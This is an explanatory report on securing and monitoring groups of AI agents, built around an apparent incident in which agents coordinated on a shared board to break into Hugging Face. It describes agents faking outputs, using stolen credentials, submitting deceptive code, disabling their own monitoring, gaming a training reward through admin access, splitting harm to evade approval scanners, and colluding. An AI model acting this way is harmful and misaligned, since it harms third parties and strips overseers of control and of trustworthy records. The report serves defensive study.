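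The investigation of the attack on Hugging Face tested attribution at a scale far beyond any benchmark. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and a copy of the store that held the main message board, with about 20 million entries. Agents had started their messages with "zz" to put them at the top of a list in reverse alphabetical order, which helped the investigators separate 1.2 million relevant entries from the rest. Most of these were fragments of files, and after reassembling them the investigators had about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages.

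Because agents could post under any name, the investigators searched the transcripts for the action that had created each message. They also looked for the agents that had read each message and acted on it, which let them follow an idea or assignment from one agent to the next.

To estimate how much their transcripts missed, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random and had an AI agent search every transcript for the source of each one. It found the exact action behind 93 messages, only the responsible agent for six, and neither for one. Some of those six came from periods that the transcripts didn't cover, because a transcript ended early or a reset had erased part of it. Wijk and colleagues concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. That is plausible, but with one miss in 100, the true share of untraced messages could be as high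 as about 5%.

The investigators had already used this check on an earlier set of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. They found that the agents in that set accounted for only about 30% of the attack-related activity, and OpenAI then supplied the larger set. From the earlier transcripts, the investigators had thought that "PHASEONE" referred to a phase of one of the agents' projects. They learned from the larger set that it was the name of an agent, usually the coordinator that handed out hundreds of assignments. If they had stopped at 285 transcripts, they might have missed one of the group's main organizers.

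The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but not for individual actions. The investigators estimated the rest from moments when an agent saw the real time, for example by running a command that prints the date. They assumed that every message between two known times took equally long, so if an agent saw 10:00 at its 40th message and 10:12 at its 100th, they placed its 60th at 10:04. When they hid known times and predicted each one from its neighbors, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of about 139,000 predictions were within five minutes, but the worst error was about nine hours. Known times tend to come in clusters, so this test mostly covered messages close to another known time, which are easier to place.

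Errors like that matter when investigators need to know who did something first. At least three agents appear to have faked a command's output before the agent whose technique spread, but the investigators couldn't be sure because the reconstructed times might have been wrong.

Faked output also undermines attribution because it makes even a full trace unreliable. In one transcript, an agent issued a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". A program the agent had set up earlier had intercepted the command and kept it from running. Agents also edited log files on their own machines, but this didn't affect the transcripts, which OpenAI's systems recorded separately.

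### What the AI analysts got wrong

The investigation used about $400,000 worth of model access over six days, or roughly $300 per transcript, which OpenAI provided for free. Most of it went to GPT-5.6 Sol, which searched the transcripts for particular kinds of behavior and wrote over a thousand pages of analysis. Wijk and colleagues say that people could not have done the work in the time available, but they also found serious mistakes in the AI analysis. One AI analyst left a large amount of data out of a figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the faked outputs entirely.

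The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project under an innocent-sounding description. The analyst that reported this didn't make clear that the submission was deceptive. When the investigators asked another analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first report may have made the behavior sound too serious, partly because other agents on the board had approved it.

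GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. Using a different company's model for some of the analysis would have reduced this risk. It might also have helped them catch more errors, since models from different companies tend to make different judgments about blame.

Tracing showed who wrote a message and who acted on it, but not what would have happened without a particular agent, because nobody could rerun the incident with that agent removed. Many of the agents may have been replaceable. Another board already existed when PHASEONE10841 started the main one, and several agents independently found ways to fake outputs. If someone had stopped PHASEONE10841 before its first message, the others might well have gathered somewhere else, much as the analyst would have found B's false price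 after someone corrected A's. Under the definition of a decisive error, it is possible that no single agent caused the attack. A better candidate for the cause is something all of the agents depended on, such as permission to write to a store that the others could read.

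## How can reading and writing in the workspace be guarded?

Ordinary software placed between the agents and their shared workspace can check who is writing, reject changes based on outdated information, and keep untrusted material from leading to a serious action. Unlike instructions in a prompt, these guards work even if a model disregards its instructions. Their main weakness is that they can't check whether a properly submitted entry is true.

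### Names, history and links

On OpenAI's message board, anyone could post under any name, so some agents invented their own signatures. A store can instead authenticate writers itself. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) describes how MemClaw, a commercial memory service for groups of agents, does this. Each agent logs in with its own credential, and the service labels what the agent writes with the name that belongs to that credential, discarding any other name the agent supplies.

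MemClaw also stores links from each entry to the entries it draws on. In a test with 50 chains of linked entries, each four steps deep, the service reconstructed every chain and identified the right writers. Three of the five researchers work for the company behind MemClaw, but they also report two faults. An agent could get around some of the access rules by requesting an entry by its ID, a fault the company fixed during the study. A filter for near-duplicates could also reject a correction before it reached the service's conflict detector. The purchasing team's correction, "unit price: 90 dollars", could be rejected this way because it differs from the wrong entry by a single character.

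An append-only history keeps every version, so a component changes an entry by adding a new one. Almon, Caliboso and colleagues, in *RAPTOR*, use this kind of log for a group of stock-trading agents, with a sender and a time on every message. Rollback goes further and undoes an entry along with whatever other components built on it. In the purchase, these safeguards would have had different effects:

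| Safeguard | What it would have changed | Why the loss could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated writers | The file shows that the price came from the searcher, not from the supplier or a human buyer | The searcher was allowed to write prices |
| Append-only history | The 9-dollar price stays on record after someone corrects it | The record doesn't stop the order |
| Provenance links | Anyone can follow the approval back to the supplier's page | Nobody has to follow the links |
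| Rollback | Withdrawing the price also withdraws the recommendation and the approval | The supplier won't cancel an order once it has gone out |

Rollback would have prevented the loss only if someone had noticed the mistake before the executor acted.

### Undoing an entry that others have used

The effects of a bad entry are harder to delete than the entry itself. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, argues that a rollback should cover the original entry and any affected summaries, saved plans, permissions and shared files. It also points out that a rollback can repair only the effects that someone has discovered. If the analyst read the wrong price and then noted "cheap supplier, use again" without linking the note to that price, the note would survive the rollback. Another survey, *Always-On Agents* (2026), found that research on agent memory rarely deals with rollback,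 and found no account of how it should work across several agents.

Marking a record as revoked isn't enough if components can still retrieve it. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), an executor, a reviewer and a planner shared a memory that contained a revoked record. Each made unsafe decisions in about 44% of 810 runs. When the executor made an unsafe decision, the reviewer agreed with it 96% of the time. Agreement was still 82% when the executor left no record of its decision, because the revoked record reached the reviewer directly. When the researchers filtered revoked records out of everything the three roles read, none made an unsafe decision in 810 runs.

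Provenance also helps with cleaning up after an attack. *memorywire* (2026) reports a test in which researchers planted 30 harmful entries in a store and compared seven ways of removing them. Each method was scored on whether it removed harmful entries, kept good ones and prevented the harmful ones from coming back. Deleting everything from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64 out of 1. No automatic method could deal with a harmful instruction inside an otherwise correct entry from a trusted source, because deleting the instruction also deleted the correct information. The searcher's entry poses a similar problem, since it comes from a legitimate writer and may be right about everything except the price.

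### Two writers and one version

Components can also damage a store by writing at the same time. Suppose the purchasing team has two analysts, A and B, who share a budget. Version 7 of the budget entry shows 20,000 dollars left, and both analysts read it before either one writes:

| Event | Without a version check | With a version check |
|---|---|---|
| A spends 9,000 dollars and writes what is left | 11,000 | 11,000, saved as version 8 |
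| B spends 5,000 dollars and writes what is left | 15,000 | Rejected, because B read version 7 |
| B reads the entry again and writes | Does not happen | 6,000, saved as version 9 |

Without the check, A's update is lost, and the file shows 9,000 dollars that the team has already spent. In a test reported in *S-Bus* (2026), four agents wrote to one entry at the same time, and the system kept only the last write. Agents silently overwrote each other's work in all 20 trials.

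Checking only the entry that a component wants to change can miss other conflicts. In the earlier example, the analyst posted its recommendation without having seen that the searcher had just corrected the price. The recommendation was a new entry, so nobody else had changed it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, use a broader rule in STORM, a system for coding agents. It accepts a write only if

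$$v_g^{\text{read}} = v_g^{\text{now}} \quad \text{for every file } g \text{ the agent has read}$$

where $v_g$ is the version number of file $g$. This rule would have rejected the analyst's recommendation. STORM then sends the agent the current text and a list of what changed, and briefly reserves the file so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's work.

Even this check runs only when a component writes. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes an agent that read an outdated support ticket and handed the case to the next agent without writing anything, so the system never checked whether the ticket had changed.

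Version checks can also block safe actions. An audit note and a failed safety test both change a record's version, but only the failed test is a reason to cancel an action. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared guards on operations such as deleting files and granting access. A version check blocked 80% of actions where the intervening change was harmless. A guard that checked safety conditions instead blocked none of these, and it let through no unsafe writes in situations its conditions covered. But when the researchers added five hazards that the conditions didn't cover, it caught none of them.

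The same experiment shows why the scaffold should keep track of version numbers. When Zheng and colleagues relied on the version number the model supplied, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, compared with none when the scaffold used its own record. In 43.7% of its proposals, one small model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different version number from the one it had seen.

### PatchBoard

In a stricter design, no component writes to the store directly. In *PatchBoard* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), components propose changes, and ordinary code commits or rejects them. At the start of a task, a model called the Architect defines the store's fields, the type of data each can hold, and which components may read or change them. For example, one component may add draft claims while only a verifier may change a claim's status.

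A component sees the part of the store that its job requires and returns a list of edits. The code commits them only if they pass every check:

1. The edits have the right format and use only permitted operations. Most components can't delete anything.
2. The component has permission to change every field it names.
3. The edits work on a temporary copy of the store. A component can include a test that a field still has the value it saw, which guards against lost updates.
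4. The edited copy has the right type of data in each field and no required fields missing.
5. The change obeys any extra rules set for the task.

The log keeps rejected proposals as well as accepted ones, with a code that identifies what the component had seen.

The researchers tested PatchBoard on ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as putting a clean apple on a dining table. Each system made 630 attempts with the same model:

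| System | Tasks solved | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| PatchBoard | 84.6% | 45,500 |
| Flock, a blackboard system | 61.6% | 64,200 |
| LangGraph, with a supervisor and three subagents | 30.8% | 368,300 |

These systems also divide up the work differently, so the checks may not explain the whole gap. The versions of PatchBoard with one part removed are more informative. Without the edit format and field definitions, PatchBoard used more than twice as many tokens per solved task. Letting components see more of the store than they needed reduced success by a similar amount.

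Zhang, Shi and colleagues also injected 200 faults of each type into PatchBoard and two simpler blackboards. The table shows how often the faults got into the store:

| Fault | Plain blackboard | Blackboard with structured entries | PatchBoard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed entry | 81% | 23% | 0% |
| Wrong field or data type | 76% | 18% | 0% |
| Unauthorized write | 68% | 52% | 0% |
| False claim | 70% | 66% | 43% |

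The zeros are expected, because the code checks for exactly those faults. False claims are harder to stop. On a set of questions that required evidence, PatchBoard was about as accurate as the other two systems, and Flock made the fewest unsupported claims.

The searcher's entry would probably have passed all five checks, because it puts a positive number in a field the searcher is allowed to fill in. The code can compare the entry with its rules and the rest of the store, but the evidence that the price is wrong is on the supplier's page. A designer could require a second source for any price far below the last one paid. With the old 90-dollar invoice in the file, that rule would have caught this mistake. It would also delay genuine bargains, and it might miss a misreading of 90 as 80.

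### Labels that follow information

Information-flow control deals with where an entry came from instead of what it says. The system gives every piece of information a trust level, and anything a component writes takes the lowest level of anything it has read:

$$T(\text{output}) = \min\{T(x_1), \dots, T(x_n)\}$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_n$ are all the items in the component's context. Labels for secrecy work similarly. If Ann, Bob and Carl may read one document, and Bob, Carl and Dee may read another, only Bob and Carl may read a summary of both. These rules are cautious because it is hard to tell which parts of its context a model used.

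Trust labels are mainly meant to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read. The system can require that a serious action depend only on trusted information. In the purchase, the supplier's page would have been untrusted, and so would the price, the recommendation and the approval. The scaffold would therefore have stopped the order and referred it to a person.

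But it would also stop every correct order, because all the prices come from suppliers' pages. If the company labeled those pages as trusted, the misread price would be trusted too, and the order would go out. A label shows where information came from, so it can't reveal that a component copied the information wrongly.

Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES, keep untrusted text away from the model that plans the work. The scaffold stores the text in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can use a second model, which has no tools, to process the contents, for example to summarize an email. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), the main difference is that CaMeL's plan can't depend on what the tools return, whereas FIDES lets the planner open a variable, which lowers the trust level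 of the planner's context. FIDES can also limit the second model to a yes-or-no answer, which is too short to contain hidden instructions.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks. In the tests with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent without policy checks, and 21 succeeded against FIDES without them. With the checks, no attacks succeeded against either agent. However, the researchers labeled a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, whereas a company would have to choose its labels without knowing where an attack might come from.

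The checks also stopped a lot of legitimate work. These are the percentages of tasks completed when there was no attack:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Kolluri and colleagues report that defenses like CaMeL and FIDES reduce task completion by up to 30%, but they argue that this comparison is unfair because companies often make unprotected agents ask a person before any serious action. Compared with that arrangement, even basic label checks reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing task completion.

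### How distrust spreads, and who can clear an entry

In a shared workspace, a few untrusted entries can soon affect almost everything, a problem researchers call label creep. Suppose a file has 100 entries, 10 of them untrusted, and each component reads ten at random before it writes. An entry counts as untrusted if its writer read any untrusted entry. The chance that all ten are trusted is about $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, so about 65 of the next 100 entries will be untrusted. The file then has 75 untrusted entries out of 200, and the chance of reading ten trusted ones falls to $0.625^{10}$, or about 1%.

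*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated the same process with secrecy labels in groups of 5 to 20 agents. Labels spread further when messages had to pass through other agents, which picked up the labels too. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents helped in every layout. Using more agents also helped, but it increased the number of links to monitor. Even in the ideal layout, where agents communicated directly and only when a task required it, the labels still restricted some of the work. The simulation used no language models, so it doesn't show how much useful work a real group would lose.

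Labeling each entry separately also reduces the problem. *AgentKernel* (2026) does this because a single label for a whole session would make most of an agent's memory unusable. Another approach is to estimate which inputs influenced an action and drop the labels of the rest. *Sightline* (2026) removed half of the unnecessary labels this way in one test, but missed real influences in 3.9% of episodes. Such estimates are difficult because information can influence an agent through a paraphrase, a decision or a memory from an earlier session, even when no text is copied (Cai and Wen, *Ghost in the Agent*, 2026).

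Someone has to decide when an untrusted entry can count as trusted. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with ten tasks for an agent. A person can approve each action separately, or mark the whole email as trusted and let the agent do all ten. Trusting the whole email takes less work, but it also approves any harmful instruction the person overlooks.

For the purchasing team, a person could clear just the price after comparing it with the supplier's page. The recommendation and approval could then go ahead without further checks if everything else the components read was trusted. The comparison would also have exposed the misreading, but only if the person looked at the page. Costa and colleagues warn that people who get too many requests may stop considering them carefully.

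Software can make some of these decisions. *APPA* (2026) lets approved programs relabel information, but only up to a limit set in advance. *SafeFlow* (2026), which tracks labels across several agents, uses language models to work out how information moved, then applies fixed rules to decide what to block. The same account of events always leads to the same decision, but the models may describe the same events differently next time.

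### Keeping components apart

Builders can avoid some of these problems by not letting components share a store. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI began moving high-risk agents into separate virtual machines with two independent layers of network controls. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services those agents can still reach. But it doesn't consider communication between agents a problem in itself.

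Separation can make agents much less useful. Liu and colleagues compared STORM with a team whose members worked on separate copies of the code and merged them at the end. The scores are the average percentage of tests passed across 16 software projects:

| Model | Shared workspace with checks | Separate copies | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.5 | 63.8 | 66.4 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 70.5 | 57.4 | 75.3 |
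| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.2 | 44.0 | 65.2 |

With all three models, the team with separate copies did worse than a single agent. Its members could make incompatible decisions and not find out until the merge. Sharing a workspace avoided much of that damage, but only one model did better as a team than as a single agent.

Whether to separate agents should therefore depend on whether their tasks are connected. OpenAI's agents each had their own test to pass, so the company could have stopped them from exchanging messages without losing anything it wanted. Coding agents that work on the same program would lose much more if they were separated. The purchasing team is between these two cases. The analyst needs the searcher's price, but the searcher, which reads outside web pages, doesn't need the login that places orders.

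Separation matters most for stores that nobody intended for messages, because they usually have none of the other guards. In OpenAI's package store, agents left messages in folder names. The shared login didn't show which agent had written a message, and nothing marked the messages as untrusted when other agents read them. Removing write permission may not be enough. OpenAI describes how an agent could leave a note for others just by requesting a page, if it puts the message in the web address and a shared index page then displays that address. A builder could give each agent a read-only login and its own private cache, so that agents can install software without being able to leave each other messages.

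## What should a monitor read: single agents, the workspace or the whole group?

A workspace's guards can reject a forged name or an outdated write, but a properly submitted entry may still be false or part of an attack, so a person or a model has to examine what the agents are doing. A monitor can read one agent's chain of thought, its actions before they run, the contents of the shared store, or statistics about the whole group. OpenAI has tested monitors of reasoning and of actions, mostly on recorded runs. Neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues tested a live monitor of the message board.

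| What the monitor reads | What it can catch | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One component's chain of thought | Plans, before the component carries them out | Honest mistakes, and anything the model leaves out | Another model has to read very long traces |
| Actions before they run | Dangerous commands, in time to block them | Harm spread over steps that each look acceptable | The agent has to wait |
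| Stored contents | Contradictions, joint plans, requests for help | Private reasoning and other channels | Entries are hard to interpret out of context |
| Statistics over the group | New channels, sudden convergence, heavy traffic | A lone agent, and whether the activity is harmful | Counting is cheap, but people must investigate |

### Reading the chain of thought

The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote openly in their reasoning about what they were doing. One that was using a leaked login wrote, "This is arguably unauthorized", according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents in their transcripts were clearly interested in falsifying the record of their actions, but the agents didn't seem interested in disguising their chains of thought. A monitor that reads reasoning can therefore catch an agent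 planning to fake the evidence that other monitors rely on.

After the incident, OpenAI used monitors to review the reasoning, actions and final outputs from millions of past runs. In one training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent discovered that its browser had full control of the machine, used this to give itself administrator access, and changed the time. Training rewarded the agent because the finished post looked correct, and the problem was visible only in the record of how the agent had done the task.

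This kind of monitor is much less useful against honest mistakes. In the purchasing example, the searcher had no bad intentions to reveal. Its reasoning would contain the wrong price, but a monitor would also need the supplier's page to detect the error.

Newer models may also reveal less in their reasoning. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and better at controlling what it wrote there. OpenAI's tests compared monitors with different access, according to an explanation quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*. One monitor saw only the model's inputs and chain of thought, and was scored on recall, the share of misbehavior it caught. Seeing the full context did not fully make up for the less revealing reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its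 new Astra model* reported that monitors with that access also did significantly worse on Astra at most output lengths.

The worst results came from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitors, so they don't show that it would do so unprompted. But lower recall also makes a drop in flags harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80 cases. If the monitor flagged 40 cases for Astra, Astra could have misbehaved 50 times with the monitor working as well as before, or 100 times with the monitor catching half as many cases. Astra also behaved better in OpenAI's other tests, so its behavior probably did improve, but we can't tell by how much from the flags alone.

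Training can make the problem worse. If a company grades a model's reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that earns a good grade. OpenAI tries not to grade reasoning, but found that it had accidentally done so while training several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It saw no clear loss of monitorability, but it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it expects that enough of this grading would harm monitorability.

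### Checking actions before they run

A reviewer that checks an action before it happens can block it regardless of the agent's reasons. OpenAI's coding tool Codex has an "auto-review" mode, in which another model checks tool calls that need elevated permissions and blocks risky ones or asks the user. In preliminary experiments on recorded runs from the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. OpenAI did not report how many runs it tested or how many harmless actions the reviewer would also have flagged.

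Catching "most" dangerous actions could be enough to stop an attack that needs several of them. Suppose an attack takes five steps and the reviewer independently catches each with a probability of 80%. The chance that all five get through is $0.2^5$, or 0.03%. But if the agents can make ten attempts at each step, the chance becomes

$$(1 - 0.8^{10})^5 \approx 0.57$$

A message board makes this easier for a group, because when one agent's attempt succeeds, all the others can use it. The protection a reviewer provides therefore depends heavily on whether a blocked agent has to stop or may try again.

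Auto-review might also have missed the board, because agents could post messages with the minimal permissions they needed to install software, so posting might never have triggered a review. OpenAI's customer filters would have flagged the high-risk ExploitGym responses as unsafe. But ExploitGym assigns hacking tasks, so a flag for hacking alone wouldn't distinguish an attack on Hugging Face from the assigned work.

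In July 2026, OpenAI described a model that got around an approval scanner through steps that could each look acceptable. The company paused internal use of it and began monitoring the whole sequence of actions. That may still not be enough for a group of agents, because Makins and colleagues, whom Anderson cites, showed that people can defeat monitors that read one agent at a time by splitting harm into parts that each look harmless.

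Reviewers also need an accurate record of what ran. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors read, whereas Wijk and colleagues found faked outputs in their transcripts. Both could be right if the logs accurately recorded false output from the machine. The agents had to set up the deception with commands that are visible in the transcripts, so a reviewer could have caught it then. Afterward, the reviewer could have approved one command while a different one ran.

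Waiting for approval slows an agent down, so some monitors, including OpenAI's monitor for outside developers, run alongside the agent instead. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns that an action may finish before the monitor identifies a concern, and that stopping the agent doesn't undo the action. If the purchasing team used such a monitor, the alert could arrive after the order had gone out. OpenAI advises developers to keep human approval for consequential actions. Its monitor doesn't cover requests made through OpenAI's Chat Completions interface, and for some other requests it can send an alert but can't stop the conversation.

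Monitors also have to run where agents can't change them. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents had weakened their own monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

### Reading the board

A monitor that reads what is stored in the workspace can find patterns that no single trace contains, such as two incompatible prices or a plan that hundreds of agents are each carrying out in part. It may also have less to read. Agents left about 63,000 messages on OpenAI's main board, not counting files. At 100 tokens each, they would total 6.3 million tokens, about the length of one or two of the longer transcripts, and Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts.

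After the attack, a few minutes of reading would have exposed the problem. Besides the messages and files, the part of the store that held the main board contained about 18.8 million other entries. Wijk and colleagues estimated from a random sample that over 90% of these were related to cheating on tests and fewer than 5% looked like ordinary use. But in the first hours, the few messages would probably have been much easier to overlook.

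A monitor that read the entries one at a time would also have struggled to understand them. Most of the board's entries were fragments of files, which meant nothing on their own. Messages were full of abbreviations and names the agents had invented, and Wijk and colleagues found them hard to interpret without the surrounding context. A useful monitor would have had to reassemble the files and follow conversations across entries.

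A monitor would also have had to know where to look. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unauthorized communication that went through the store. A monitor that read only the board would have missed the messages agents left elsewhere in the store and the files they exchanged through outside services.

Vaid's experiment with coding teams is the closest thing to a controlled test. The AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but the rejected code stayed in the file, and many agents that saw it cheated anyway. A monitor that reads the workspace therefore needs to be able to remove or hide an entry, or at least alert something that can.

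### Counting instead of reading

A monitor can detect some warning signs without understanding the messages. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) notes that the wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Edits tend to cluster because people go back to fix their own typing errors, so an alarm would have to allow for several in a day, but even one set at 20 a day would have gone off almost immediately. OpenAI doesn't run the wiki, so it would have needed to count the posts its own agents were sending out.

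An overseer could watch a group for at least three changes: a new channel, a jump in traffic, and a sudden convergence on one goal. In the Hugging Face incident, the new channel was visible on July 8, as soon as agents began creating oddly named folders in a store meant for software packages. The convergence came on July 11, when the attack drew in most of the active agents and accounted for roughly 60% of the board's messages and files by the afternoon. By then, agents had already broken into Hugging Face, so an alarm for new channels would have been much more useful than one for convergence.

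Wijk and colleagues reconstructed the hourly traffic only afterward, and neither they nor OpenAI tested these measures as live alarms. But the alerts that OpenAI's responders investigated during the summer, including the one on June 27, came from ordinary infrastructure monitoring, which picked up network scanning, the store's failure and unusual account activity. This is evidence that such alerts can work without access to the agents' reasoning, though they didn't lead to an effective response before the attack.

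OpenAI is extending this monitoring to more of its research systems. It is also adding tripwires, which are decoys that should attract no legitimate activity, and automated probes that regularly check whether the alarms work.

An overseer can't tell from group statistics whether a change is harmful. A group that has just found a useful shared library may also produce a burst of traffic and converge on one file, and a single agent may do serious damage without changing the totals.

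### What a test after the event can show

OpenAI's strongest claim is that the chain-of-thought monitoring system it had deployed by August would have caught the initial activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. The main board opened at 16:01 UTC on July 8, and Hugging Face's servers first disclosed credentials to an agent at 04:38 on July 11. If OpenAI is counting back from that disclosure, the page would have come within 37 hours of the board's first message and before an agent posted working Hugging Face logins on the morning of July 10, giving staff time to prevent the attack.

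The monitors did not run on the tests involved in the incident, so this is an estimate of what they would have done. It is weaker evidence than a live test would give, because OpenAI already knew what it was looking for. OpenAI also acknowledges that during its investigation it improved its monitors' recall for the kinds of behavior in the incident. If the deployed system included those improvements, OpenAI tested it on the same incident it had used to improve it. The company warns that future incidents may look different.

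A recorded run also can't show how agents would react to being blocked, because it contains only what they did when nobody interfered. A live agent that hits a block may stop, ask for permission or try another route, and the other agents may learn from what happens to it.

OpenAI did not report how often the same monitors, with the same settings, would have paged staff about harmless runs. That false-alarm rate matters because a monitor that flags everything would also have given more than a day's warning.

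In a prospective test, researchers would fix the monitor and its alarm threshold before running it on new agents. Some of the runs would contain misbehavior that the monitor's builders hadn't seen, and the researchers would count detections and false alarms. They would also record how the people on call responded, since an alert helps only if someone stops the agents.

OpenAI may already have some evidence of this kind. Before the incident, it was monitoring reasoning in many of its major training runs, and the first message board appeared during training. Its August reports do not make clear whether the monitors covered the training in which the board appeared or, if they did, what they found.

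### Half an hour to rule out a false alarm

OpenAI's response plan sets two 30-minute limits. The first is a target for the monitoring system to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity comes to light. The second applies to the most severe alerts, such as one for an agent crossing a critical security boundary, which page staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

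In June, on-call staff let a run continue after working out what had caused the alert. Under the new rule, either uncertainty or a confirmed problem is a reason to pause. OpenAI is also developing severity levels that will specify which behaviors staff must escalate, including unauthorized coordination between agents. These levels could help avoid a repeat of June, when staff understood the alert but didn't treat it as serious.

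If both limits run out, agents have an hour before anyone stops them. On July 11, an agent uploaded a malicious dataset to Hugging Face at 04:35. The servers disclosed credentials three minutes later, and the credentials were on the message board by 05:04. Even if everyone had followed the rule, an alert triggered by the upload could have come too late to prevent this. It could still have limited the damage, because the agents didn't run their first command on Hugging Face's servers until 16:07 and didn't gain administrator access to a cluster until around midnight. To prevent the break-in, something earlier would have had to trigger the alert, such as activity on the message board.

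OpenAI is working on software that would end a test if paged staff don't respond, and it eventually wants severe problems to trigger a fully automatic shutdown. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For models in Astra's class, the requirement covers all use of tools. OpenAI also monitors customers' use of tools with Astra, which it says takes a significant amount of computing power.

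### False alarms among 1,200 agents

Monitoring many agents multiplies the opportunities for error. Suppose a monitor checks each of 1,200 agents once, and has a 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm about each. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.999^{1200} \approx 0.70$$

or about 70%. With hourly checks, the monitor would raise about 29 false alarms a day. To keep the chance of any false alarm in one round of checks down to 5%, the rate for each agent would have to be about one in 23,400.

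The monitor would also have to watch all the agents that might misbehave, not just the 1,200 that used OpenAI's board. Suppose there are 20,000, and the monitor catches 90% of those that misbehave. The expected results from one round of checks are:

| Agents misbehaving | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 20 | 4% |
| 53 | 48 | 20 | 71% |
| 1,200 | 1,080 | 19 | 98% |

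The middle row uses the number of agents that had posted on the main board after three hours. Staff have the best chance of preventing an attack when only one agent is involved, but that is also when an alarm is most likely to be false. If all 20 false alarms counted as severe and each took the full 30 minutes to rule out, investigating them would take ten hours. A rule that makes people pause work unless they can disprove an alarm therefore needs a very low rate of false alarms, or staff may start looking for reasons to dismiss alarms.

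### When pooling helps

An overseer can reduce false alarms by waiting until the monitor flags several agents in the same round, instead of acting on every flag. With 1,200 well-behaved agents and the same 0.1% rate, the monitor would falsely flag 1.2 agents per round on average. An overseer who waited for at least five flags would have a false alarm in only 0.8% of rounds.

Pooling can also make a weak monitor useful. Suppose 53 of the 1,200 agents are using a secret board, and the monitor has only a 20% chance of detecting each one. It would raise at least five flags about 99% of the time. But a rule that requires five flags would almost certainly miss one agent acting alone, so an overseer would also need separate alarms for actions that are dangerous on their own.

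These figures assume that the monitor's errors are independent. If every pair of signals has the same correlation $\rho$, then $n$ signals are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones when an overseer averages them. With $\rho = 0.01$, 1,200 agents give about as much information as 92 independent signals. With $\rho = 0.1$, they give as much as ten, and adding more agents barely helps.

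False flags are likely to be correlated when the agents run on the same model and face the same conditions. Suppose that in 1% of rounds, a broken software package makes a tenth of the agents probe the network in a harmless way that the monitor mistakes for an attack. The monitor then raises about 120 flags at once, far above the threshold of five. The overall rate of false alarms rises from 0.8% to about 1.8%, and watching more agents can't bring it below 1%.

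Missed cases can be correlated too, since a monitor that doesn't recognize a new kind of misbehavior will miss it in every agent. Combining different kinds of evidence helps more than collecting the same kind from more agents. If one alert is based on a burst of new folders and another on a worrying chain of thought, they are less likely to be wrong for the same reason than two alerts from the same monitor reading similar reasoning.

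### Can the board sway the monitor?

A monitor that is a language model has to read the same persuasive text as the agents. During the attack, one agent decided it shouldn't harm real infrastructure. Another then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the hesitant agent treated the message as authorization and continued. A monitor could make the same mistake if it doesn't know who is authorized to approve what.

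The investigators found some evidence of this. The AI analysts that Wijk and colleagues used tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying, and one judged a deceptive act less harshly because other agents had approved of it. The investigators also worried that reading so many transcripts of agents colluding could make the analysts more inclined to collude.

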